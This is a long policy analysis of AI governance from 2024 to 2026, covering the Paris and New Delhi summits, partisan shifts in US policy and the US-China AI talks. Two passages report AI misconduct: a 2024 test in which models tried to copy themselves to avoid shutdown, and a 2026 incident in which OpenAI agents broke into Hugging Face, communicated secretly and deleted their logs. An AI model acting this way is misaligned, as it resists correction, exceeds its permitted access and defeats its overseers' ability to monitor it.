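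Vance's argument about workers had an even looser connection to the statement. He said that AI would "never replace" human beings, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Says AI Will Never Replace Humans*. In a passage in Grabien's *J.D. Vance*, he predicted that Americans trained to use AI would attract businesses that had moved jobs abroad, and he linked this to the administration's limits on immigration. On this view, American workers gain from fast adoption of AI, and anything that slows it would leave them with fewer jobs. If his prediction is wrong and AI does replace workers, they would need a different policy.

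### Who wanted the change

Technology investors had good access to the new administration. Vance had worked in venture capital, and in March 2025 he spoke at an event hosted by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm and a Trump donor, had called DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Investors in AI companies have a financial interest in light regulation, and Andreessen's comparison gave the government a patriotic reason for it.

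Opponents of regulation also welcomed the Paris speech. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised it in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of risk-averse European rules. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" after summits that had focused on safety. Both responses came after the speech, so they are not evidence that either group persuaded Vance.

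The AI companies were divided. Sam Altman of OpenAI dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe, while Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" to address the risks, according to Adamson and Madhani.

Sceptics of international bodies had reason to oppose the talks regardless of the agenda. Trump's first administration had left or moved to leave the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council. In 2025, Kraus recounts, Trump's second administration withdrew most of its officials from the Aspen Security Forum, a foreign policy conference in Colorado, and accused it of promoting "the evil of globalism". Given this record, the administration was unlikely to welcome a UN process on AI.

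Some people on the right wanted stricter rules for technology companies. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to use Trump's tax and spending bill to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn opposed the ban, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The dissent was weaker than that margin suggests, because some of the ban's supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. Common Dreams reports that a House Republican introduced a temporary version two months later.

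Vance tried to hold these groups together. According to The Blaze, he told the investors in March that American industry had to stop depending on cheap labour and that innovation need not harm American workers. The dissenters did not cause him the same difficulty abroad, because their complaints were about children, jobs and the power of large companies. They wanted states to be free to regulate, and few of them were enthusiastic about the UN.

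Republicans also disagreed with each other about China. Risch and his colleagues wanted to end scientific cooperation with China, but in July 2025 a group of House Republicans asked for looser rules on chip exports so that American companies could win foreign markets (Mueller, 2025, *Republicans urge Commerce to finalize AI policy*). Neither group asked for AI safety talks with China.

### How much of the reversal was partisan?

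Before the election, the Democratic platform defended Biden's record, while the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal his executive order on AI, calling it dangerous and saying it imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Trump fulfilled that campaign promise when he repealed the order.

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, six months after the Republican platform had promised the repeal, so the release cannot have caused that decision. It may still have made the administration less willing to compromise in Paris three weeks later.

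| Policy | Biden, 2023–24 | Trump, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI safety | Signed it | Repealed it on his first day |
| Summit texts | Endorsed those of Bletchley and Seoul | Refused to sign in Paris |
| United Nations | Sponsored a resolution on AI | Rejected "global governance" |
| AI talks with China | One official meeting and the Peru understanding | None |
| American testing institute | Created it | Renamed it and kept it |
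| Chip export controls on China | Expanded them | Kept them in revised form |
| Federal law on frontier AI | None | None |

Most of the policies and programs that changed had become associated with Biden or with international institutions, while most of those that survived served national security. The testing institute, for example, continued to test models even though, like the executive order, it had no law of its own to protect it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all made arrangements for the institute to evaluate their advanced models. The Energy Department's nuclear agency has also been assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, under both presidents. The new government was evidently willing to study dangerous AI capabilities, so its hostility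 to "AI safety" was partly a reaction to what it thought the phrase meant.

In April 2025, Kraus reports, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy organisation of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship on race and gender. Many in his party understood "AI safety" in the same way. Kraus concedes that the term sometimes covers misinformation, diversity and climate change. The Paris statement touched on some of these subjects, which gave the Trump administration a reason to dislike it.

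Republicans were once less suspicious of international work on AI. In 2020, under Trump, the United States helped found the Global Partnership on AI, a group of countries that pledged to support "responsible and human-centric" development. Kratsios was then the government's chief technology officer. By the time Trump returned to office, Biden had made AI safety part of his own programme, the EU had written a law on AI, and prominent technology investors had joined Trump's coalition. The party's position on international talks depended on who was in its coalition and what people had come to associate with the talks.

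Democrats were not united behind strict rules either. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, signed one of the main state AI laws in 2024 and then supported a federal moratorium on such laws. Both parties also saw China as a rival. In late 2024, while Biden was still president, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A Democratic successor would probably have kept the chip controls and faced the same pressure to stay ahead. But that president would probably have had little reason to repeal Biden's order or refuse to sign in Paris, since Biden had endorsed similar texts.

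American policy on AI changed because Trump brought different advisers and allies into government, not because voters demanded it. AI was a minor issue in the 2024 campaign, and surveys since the reversal have found majorities in both parties in favour of safety standards.

The change of president is a weaker explanation for the end of the talks with China. Biden remained in office for eight months after the Geneva meeting without holding a second one. The Next Web's *US and China reportedly plan a fresh round of AI talks* says that the channel "faltered after a single meeting". Any successor would have inherited the disagreement over export controls.

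The Asia Society analysis mainly blames how the two governments had organised the talks. In its account, diplomats and White House staff ran the channel, and no agency on either side had both the technical knowledge to assess frontier models and the authority to act on the results. When the American officials left in January 2025, nobody in Washington had both the job of continuing the talks and the standing to insist on them. This account is hard to reconcile with Singer's description of an American team of technical experts, though a delegation can include experts without a permanent agency behind it. Such an agency might have kept lower-level contacts going, but it could not have made the new president interested in the talks, and the safety institute survived only with a new name and new priorities.

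## France and India: hosting a summit for an audience at home

Emmanuel Macron hosted the third AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and Narendra Modi hosted the fourth in New Delhi a year later. Both leaders had lost ground in parliamentary elections in mid-2024, and both used their summits to announce large investments. Safety took up much less of the agenda than it had at Bletchley. Domestic politics helps explain this, but both leaders seem to have cared about investors and foreign governments at least as much as voters. There is little sign that the Paris summit made Macron more popular.

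### Macron's reasons for hosting

Macron's alliance lost its absolute majority in the National Assembly in 2022, and after the snap election he called in June 2024 it was no longer the largest bloc. Energy Connects' *Macron's G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026) reports that the 2024 defeat halted his programme of tax cuts and labour-market reform, and that promoting France as an AI hub then became central to his economic message. His advisers named the AI effort Project Marengo, after Napoleon's victory in 1800, which also secured his hold on power. In December 2024 parliament dismissed Macron's prime minister, Michel Barnier. A president without a majority can still receive foreign leaders and court investors, because neither requires a vote in parliament.

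But the lost election cannot explain why France hosted a summit, because France had agreed at Bletchley in November 2023 to host it. The election probably doesn't explain the change of title from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" either. Anne Bouverot, the envoy whom Macron had put in charge of the event early in 2024, was already using the new title in a podcast interview on 25 July, less than three weeks after the final round of voting (Audioboom, *Anne Bouverot, President Macron's Special Envoy for AI, calls for action*, 2024).

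France's earlier campaign to soften the EU's AI Act is better evidence of what Macron wanted. Kraus links it to Mistral, a French AI start-up that raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been Macron's minister for digital affairs and a founding member of his party. O warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if complying with it cost too much. In a joint paper later in 2023, France, Germany and Italy called for self-regulation so that European firms could compete.

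Few companies have had such direct access to a head of state. But Macron had supported start-ups since 2017, so O may only have told him what he already believed. Italy took the same position on the AI Act, though it had no company comparable to Mistral.

Foreign competition became more pressing just before the summit. In mid-January 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and other technology leaders had an anxious lunch with Macron at the Élysée, according to Kritik Bakış's *The 15 days that upended Macron's vision for European AI* (2025). President Trump then announced Stargate, a huge American data-centre project, and DeepSeek released its R1 model. Days before the summit, the United Arab Emirates agreed to spend more than €30 billion on a data centre in France, which one of Macron's advisers called "proof of France's attractiveness".

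Macron announced a total of €109 billion of investment. He had personally negotiated the Emirati part, and Energy Connects describes the total as an answer to Stargate. French Tech Journal's *AI Summit for Action Day 1* reports that he also promised a "Notre Dame strategy" for AI, a reference to how quickly France had rebuilt the cathedral after the 2019 fire. Rivalry with America and China may therefore explain the size of the announcements, but not the summit's title, which was chosen earlier.

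### The Paris agenda and statement

Bletchley had been limited to about 100 people. Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, which notes that the larger guest list made agreement harder but helped France attract investment. A long guest list can also shift attention away from frontier safety, even if nobody opposes discussing it. Most of the additional countries had no company that trains frontier models, so their delegates had little to say about testing such models and good reason to ask how their own citizens would get to use them.

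Safety was one of the summit's five themes, alongside public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance, but the agenda did not mention loss of control. The sessions ran in parallel. On the second day, companies and investors had their own Business Day at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*.

In his speech, Macron described a European model of AI that protects intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS points out that the EU had built its approach around fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness. Macron also used the slogan "plug, baby, plug" to advertise France's nuclear electricity to data-centre builders.

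The first priority in the summit's statement was to make AI more accessible and so reduce "digital divides" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories announced a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs.

On safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, took note of the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". The word "safety" still appears in the statement, so CSIS slightly overstates the change when it writes that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. However, the statement omits the specific dangers that delegates had discussed at Bletchley, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

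### The critics and the organisers' reply

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign, calling the text vague and unambitious. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had said beforehand that France seemed to want to "charge ahead" without placing any obligations on companies. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, thought the organisers were turning a safety summit into "a French industry fair".

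Bouverot replied that they were "broadening the conversation". She described the mood around Bletchley as "a bit of a science fiction moment" and said of loss of control, "There's no evidence of that risk today." That claim was too strong even then. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research had reported that some leading models, when faced with being shut down in a test, tried to copy themselves to another server. The scenario was invented and the attempts failed, but the experiment was some evidence of the risk.

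Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, agreed with the organisers that spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries was important. But he argued that losing control of AI would be severe enough to justify precautions before scientists agreed on how likely it was. Bouverot wanted to work "from the level of scientific consensus". They disagreed largely about what governments should do while experts remain divided, so new test results might not have settled the matter.

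Other observers welcomed the change. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* calls fears about human extinction a distraction from more urgent risks. But the urgent risks it lists include chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, which the Paris statement also neglected.

Bouverot has since defended the lack of American and British signatures, arguing in The American Bazaar that universal agreement is unrealistic and that voluntary coalitions can make progress without it. Such coalitions work well for projects like an observatory on jobs, which benefits its members regardless of who else joins. They work less well for frontier AI, because American companies build many of the most capable models and a coalition without the US government has little influence over them.

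Macron's opponents in France gave him little reason to say more about extreme risks. David Cormand, a French Green member of the European Parliament, complained in Kulturaustausch of a "flashy summit" with no real vision for a European AI that served the public interest. The left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon wanted to free French technology from American influence, according to Energy Connects, while the right-wing National Rally supported faster permits for data centres. Their concerns were independence and growth, and a summit that promoted French AI addressed both fairly well.

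### India's aims and its electoral calendar

Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) lost its majority in the 2024 general election and has since governed with coalition partners. The next general election is not due until 2029, but four large states, Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu and West Bengal, were due to vote in spring 2026, about two months after the summit. This timing is weak evidence of an electoral plan, though the government may have welcomed it. When the Paris summit ended, observers already expected India to host the next one, and February 2026 was a year later.

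The government's handling of the results is better evidence that it had a domestic audience in mind. Its press release described "a broad-based global consensus". Indian outlets repeated the phrase, including The Week in *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) and the state broadcaster in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented the declaration as a reflection of Modi's own vision, and NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) called the outcome a "sweeping global endorsement". Readers of this coverage would have learned that the world had agreed with India, but not how little it had agreed to.

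Ministers claimed investment as the summit's other main achievement. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the information technology minister, called the summit a "grand success" and put the infrastructure commitments at more than $250 billion, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives $200 billion.

India also wanted to speak for poorer countries. At the time of the Paris summit, which India co-chaired, Public First found that India was promoting AI development in the global South and warning that heavy-handed global rules could keep out new companies. This position also suited Indian companies, and the government had reason to listen to them. In March 2024, weeks before the general election, it had told companies to seek its permission before releasing certain AI models, but quickly backed down when the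 industry objected.

Voters seem to have had less influence on India's position. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, conducted two months before the summit, Indian respondents tended to favour safety and international rules. A government that followed public opinion might have proposed a text with more about safety.

### What governments endorsed in New Delhi

India called its event the AI Impact Summit and organised the declaration around seven themes, or "chakras". One was "secure and trusted AI". The others included economic growth, science, skills and wider access to AI.

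The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated nine days before the date on the final text, shows what India was asking governments to accept. It does not contain the word "safety". Its section on secure and trusted AI says understanding "potential security aspects" remains important, and favours voluntary, industry-led measures and policies that "enable innovation". It also describes a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks that countries could adapt. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about three pages. The final declaration has the same opening words and seven themes, though the rest of the wording may have changed.

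| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Host's position in parliament | No majority; government had fallen in December | Majority only with coalition partners |
| Next national election | 2027, and Macron cannot stand | Due by 2029 |
| Investment announced | €109 billion | $200 billion to over $250 billion |
| Countries taking part | More than 100 | About 118 |
| Endorsements | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 86 countries and two organisations at first |
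| United States and Britain | Both refused | Both endorsed |

The figure for participation in New Delhi comes from The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). China and Russia were among the original endorsers of the declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala endorsed it after the summit, bringing the total to 91.

The United States endorsed the text even though Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios had rejected global AI governance in New Delhi that same week. But the draft contained little he would object to. It included a promise to respect national sovereignty and left out the Paris statement's references to gender equality and linguistic diversity. By this time, no American government needed to fear that endorsing such a text would bind it to anything.

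Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its official objection in Paris about national security, because the Indian draft was no stronger on that subject. The more obvious difference between the two summits is that the United States also endorsed the text in New Delhi, which supports the view that Britain had refused in Paris largely to stay aligned with the United States.

A host who wants a long list of endorsements has an incentive to remove whatever any large country dislikes. On the strictness scale used earlier for win-sets, the New Delhi text was close to 0, where almost every government can agree. The host can announce a success at home, but the declaration loses most of its power to change what anyone does. The French government was less accommodating and kept language on sustainability and inclusion that the Americans disliked, and two important signatures were missing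 as a result. This was less of a political risk for Macron than it would have been for Modi, because Macron's main claim to success was the investment, which did not depend on signatures.

### Did voters notice?

If hosting were mainly a display for voters, a successful summit should make the host more popular. France offers a fairly direct test because Elabe, in its *Observatoire politique* (2025), polls about 1,000 adults each month on whether they trust the president to deal with the country's main problems. Elabe conducted the February 2025 interviews on the summit's second day and the day after.

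| Poll | Trust in Macron | Events at the time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 27 percent | Paris Olympics |
| January 2025 | 18 percent, a record low | Aftermath of the government's fall |
| 11–12 February 2025 | 21 percent | AI summit on 10–11 February |
| 11–12 March 2025 | 27 percent | A week after Macron's televised address on international tensions |
| July 2025 | 22 percent | Spring gains fading |

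February's three-point rise in trust in Macron could be due to chance, given the sample sizes. Elabe did not mention the summit in its analysis of the results. Trust rose by ten points among managers and professionals, who may have been more likely than most people to follow a technology summit. But that group was small, and its trust in him had already risen by four points the month before. The larger rise in March followed his address, and Elabe noted that it came amid growing international tensions. Elabe reported that trust had returned to about its February level by July.

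Prestige abroad can even count against a leader at home, since some people may resent a president who spends his time on international events. In March 2025, one respondent to Toluna Harris Interactive's *Baromètre de confiance politique* (2025) said they distrusted Macron because he cared more about his image abroad than about France. We can't tell from a single response how common this view was.

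A summit about opportunity fit the public mood better than one about danger would have. Kraus cites Ipsos polling in which French optimism about the net benefits of AI products rose ten points between 2022 and 2024. Macron may have been partly following public opinion, even if the summit did little to change it.

The summit's effect on voters is harder to measure in India. Any effect on a general election will have to last until 2029, and voters in the 2026 state elections were choosing state governments and had many local issues to consider. Favourable headlines show that the Indian government tried to impress people, but not that it succeeded.

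Macron cannot run again, so he had little to gain personally from winning votes. By June 2026, when he was preparing to host technology executives at a G7 summit in the Alps, his aim was to secure a legacy, according to Energy Connects. The investments could help his political allies if they create jobs before the 2027 election, but it is far from certain that they will go ahead. The cloud company Fluidstack abandoned a €10 billion supercomputing project in France. Local resistance to data centres was also growing because of the power and water they use, so some projects that go ahead may lose his allies votes.

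The display argument is therefore most persuasive when the audience includes investors and foreign governments as well as voters. Both hosts wanted investors to see a country that welcomed AI companies, and both wanted other governments to treat them as powers in a field that the United States and China dominate. Success with those audiences could later help them with voters. Seeking investment also gave them a reason to play down safety, because it is harder to promote a technology while dwelling on its dangers. But the wish for investment does not force a host to neglect safety. At Bletchley, Sunak had pursued both by promising tests without an AI law.

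### Access as a demand in its own right

Another reading is that the agenda changed because more countries had a say in it. Many of the governments that joined in Paris and New Delhi had not been invited to Bletchley, and wider access to AI was a serious concern for them. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in a speech that most developing nations were being "left out in the cold" while a few companies and countries raced ahead. eTrade for all similarly calls Paris a success because it moved from safety towards innovation and the public good.

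Governments from poorer countries also brought their own concerns to Paris. Public First reports that they worried about their ability to deal with misinformation and deepfakes, which could disrupt elections and cause unrest. An official facing that problem might well have seen a summit about future systems escaping human control as a luxury. The host's publicity therefore doesn't account for everything that displaced frontier safety.

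The main objection to widening the summits' agenda is that other forums already covered access. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the UN, the G20 and others were working on how to share AI's benefits when the Bletchley series began. The series was meant to provide a place to discuss advanced capabilities and extreme risks, which those forums lacked. Widening its agenda created another forum on access but left no regular summit devoted to frontier safety.

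The New Delhi draft also did little for the countries that wanted access. Its main proposal on access, a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, was voluntary and non-binding, and governments only had to "take note" of it. The draft did not oblige rich countries to provide money, chips or models. Fortune reported that the week produced more investment than binding commitments, and that some people who had hoped for a real shift in global governance left with mixed feelings. Both hosts could satisfy their own needs without meeting the demand for access.

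India held an even larger summit a year after Paris, although some European officials had already lost patience with the meetings. After Paris, they told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN's scientific panel and other existing bodies.

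## The Trump administration's AI talks with Beijing in 2026

In 2026 President Trump, whose government had rejected global governance of AI, met Xi Jinping three times, and AI came up each time. Their governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and an incident channel through which each would tell the other about dangerous AI events. Officials' alarm at a new AI model best explains why the talks began in the spring. But the two governments attached the talks to their trade negotiations, and by late November they had not publicly defined an AI incident.

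| Date in 2026 | Event | Result for the AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model | US officials explore an emergency channel with China |
| May | Trump visits Beijing | Agreement to begin talks on AI safety |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No US–China meeting follows over the summer |
| About 20 September | Trade negotiators meet in the United States | First AI dialogue, according to China |
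| Late September | Xi visits Washington | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| 16 November | Washington tightens its rules on AI chips | Beijing threatens countermeasures |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Spoken understanding on human control of military AI |
| 27 November | Reported date of the next AI dialogue | Unconfirmed |

### From Mythos to the Beijing summit

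The AI model Mythos could break into the systems of governments, banks and hospitals. Days before Trump flew to Beijing in May, officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about whether to revive talks on an emergency channel. A senior official said that the White House wanted a line of communication for AI like those the two countries had on other sensitive matters, but had not decided how formal it should be. Jake Sullivan, who had found Trump's incoming team uninterested in such talks, said that this had "all changed in the past few weeks."

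Officials named Mythos as the reason for the change of course at the time, which is unusually direct evidence of a cause. They had a reason to emphasise it, since blaming a new danger is more comfortable than admitting an old mistake. But Sullivan had no such reason, and he dated the change to the same few weeks.

Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal discussions with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a race with a single winner. The White House was therefore more open to talks than most of Washington, but it was asking for little, since an emergency line does not limit anyone's AI development or need a vote in Congress.

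### The summer delay and the September agreement

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. Little followed for four months. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*, OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped until Hugging Face told it. An independent investigation found that the agents had communicated secretly and edited and deleted their activity logs.

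The breach was close to the kind of event an incident channel is meant to handle, but it did not lead to a meeting. A week before Xi's visit to Washington, Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the newspaper that the two sides should have held at least one dialogue by then. He thought it "entirely unlikely" that they still would, and said the stalemate probably suited both leaders.

Kennedy was right about the summer but a little too pessimistic about September. On the weekend before the summit, trade negotiators from both countries met in the United States and discussed AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes their wider economic consultations as candid and constructive. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations.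 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the AI discussion. They also had to discuss tariffs and two new bodies for trade and investment, so it was less substantial than a separate meeting of AI officials would have been.

The White House published the summit's results late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they included a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's foreign ministry described the same two results but wrote "AI" throughout. At the time, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

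Neither government explained what counts as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. The article also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why a channel might be useful: if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could convince the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

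Domestic law may be a bigger obstacle than the definition. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each government would first have to require its main AI companies to report serious incidents. Then the two governments would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident it hasn't heard about, and in the Hugging Face case even the company responsible did not know.

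Unless US companies are required to report to their government, the United States could unintentionally fail to warn China, an example of what Putnam calls involuntary defection. China's government can more easily order its companies to report, but Washington would have little way to check whether Beijing passed the reports on.

### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next stage of the talks to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies (APEC).

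Xi and Trump took very different public positions. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the approaches in the two speeches.

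But Trump described his private conversation with Xi differently. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump told Fox News, "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided the regulations did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Back in Washington on 20 November, he said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails".

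These statements are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies rather than to all restraint. Unlike UN rules, a private understanding with Xi lets him decide what it means and when to drop it. It also lets him promise safety to worried voters and freedom to investors at the same time, because there is no text to check his promises against.

Bessent gave the only specific example of a guardrail, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Later in the interview, he said more narrowly that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The narrower version would leave smaller attacks and most battlefield decisions to each side's discretion. VOA found no mention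 of the agreement in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

The understanding is broader than the nuclear one that Biden reached with Xi in Peru, but the White House at least included that one in a readout. The new understanding requires little of the American armed forces for now. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Congress could make human responsibility a legal requirement, and Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills on the subject in June, but neither had passed.

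In September the two governments had agreed to hold another AI dialogue by November. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade consultations. On 24 November, a column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the meeting as upcoming. Whether it took place is unconfirmed. The presidents discussed some of the same subjects in Shenzhen, but their conversation was not the announced dialogue between officials.

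Trade talks moved faster. Officials held the first meeting of a new Board of Trade by video on 13 November. Its agriculture group met in Beijing ten days later for two days of talks on farm products and market access, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

### Who wanted talks

Within the administration, Bessent did the most to turn the idea into an agreement. Other officials had come to see frontier models as a danger as well as an asset. The Los Angeles Times reports that parts of the administration were "spooked" by these models and reversed course over the summer to back a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced ones. Support for talks with China grew alongside support for modest domestic rules.

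Chow reports that former officials said safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress in AI, and into its risks and vulnerabilities. Even an official who distrusts Beijing and expects it to break any promise could accept this argument. Its weakness is that China would learn about American systems in the same way, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

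On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed outside evaluators within AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Employees of AI companies made a similar appeal in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Companies can admit evaluators on their own, but they need governments to bring China into any agreement, so calls for global cooperation are partly directed at the White House.

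These insiders could speak about the technology with more authority than most campaigners, but the companies' message on China was mixed. Days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said at a public forum that America had to stay in the lead and that "you cannot do safety from second place." A president could reasonably take that as advice to talk to China but concede nothing.

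Some campaigners wanted far more than an incident channel. Connor Leahy of ControlAI argued for a verifiable international regime in which the United States and China would monitor each other to prevent either from building AI that keeps improving itself. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and demanded that Congress pause advanced AI development. The essay appeared three days after the Shenzhen meeting, too late to affect any of the year's summits.

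### Who opposed or limited them

Trump's team was still divided in September over whether to negotiate with China. Top officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. That doubt is a strong objection to limits on training powerful models, which one side could secretly break, but a weaker objection to an emergency line. Washington can benefit from being able to ask questions during a crisis without trusting every message from Beijing, though a false reassurance could do harm.

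China hawks also drew on past negotiations to make their case. Many in Washington believe that the terms of China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's cyberattack agreements with Beijing put American companies at a disadvantage. In both cases, according to the Los Angeles Times, China presented itself as the weaker party and won concessions. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the Biden administration, said in May that any AI diplomacy with China needed "clear-eyed expectations". By September he thought the Trump administration seemed ready to engage but "rightfully cautious".

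Suspicions that China was copying American models made concessions harder to defend. In April the White House science office accused Chinese actors of large-scale "distillation", training a model on the outputs of a better one to reproduce its abilities cheaply. The office did not accuse the Chinese government of approving it. Anyone who believes the accusations might wonder why American experts should explain to Chinese officials how they test the best American systems.

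Trump argued that restraint would make America lose its lead. In mid-September he called the growing concern about AI's dangers a "hoax" and wrote that the only protection needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also described opposition to AI and data centres as a conspiracy that pleased only China. Less than two weeks later his government announced a dialogue with China on AI's dangers.

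Trump's hoax remark may have been aimed more at people who wanted AI laws than at the talks. He was responding to domestic critics who were demanding regulation, and agreeing with them would have made federal rules harder to resist. Talks with Xi did not commit him to such rules. His hostility to China on other issues probably also protected him from accusations of weakness, an advantage that hawkish leaders have had in nuclear diplomacy. But because of the remark, foreign officials had to judge whether the president believed in the problem his Treasury secretary was negotiating about.

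### Chip exports and the dispute between Treasury and Commerce

Chip export controls dominated the Geneva talks in 2024. By November 2026, the two governments were mostly keeping AI safety separate from the controls. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, Beijing called for coordination on AI safety and did not mention the controls, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

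Washington had given Beijing a new reason to raise US export controls. Existing rules restricted direct sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same computing power from data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop this by requiring licences for chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures.

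The new rule came during a quarrel within Trump's cabinet. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, had reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's chips, and US authorities were investigating whether it had sent some of them to China. Bessent said on 13 November that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list. He blamed the delay on the Commerce Department, run by Howard Lutnick, saying "Commerce has the pen," according to The Times of Israel's *US Treasury chief blames Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports*. Two days earlier, *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) had reported that Bessent had confronted Lutnick at the White House.

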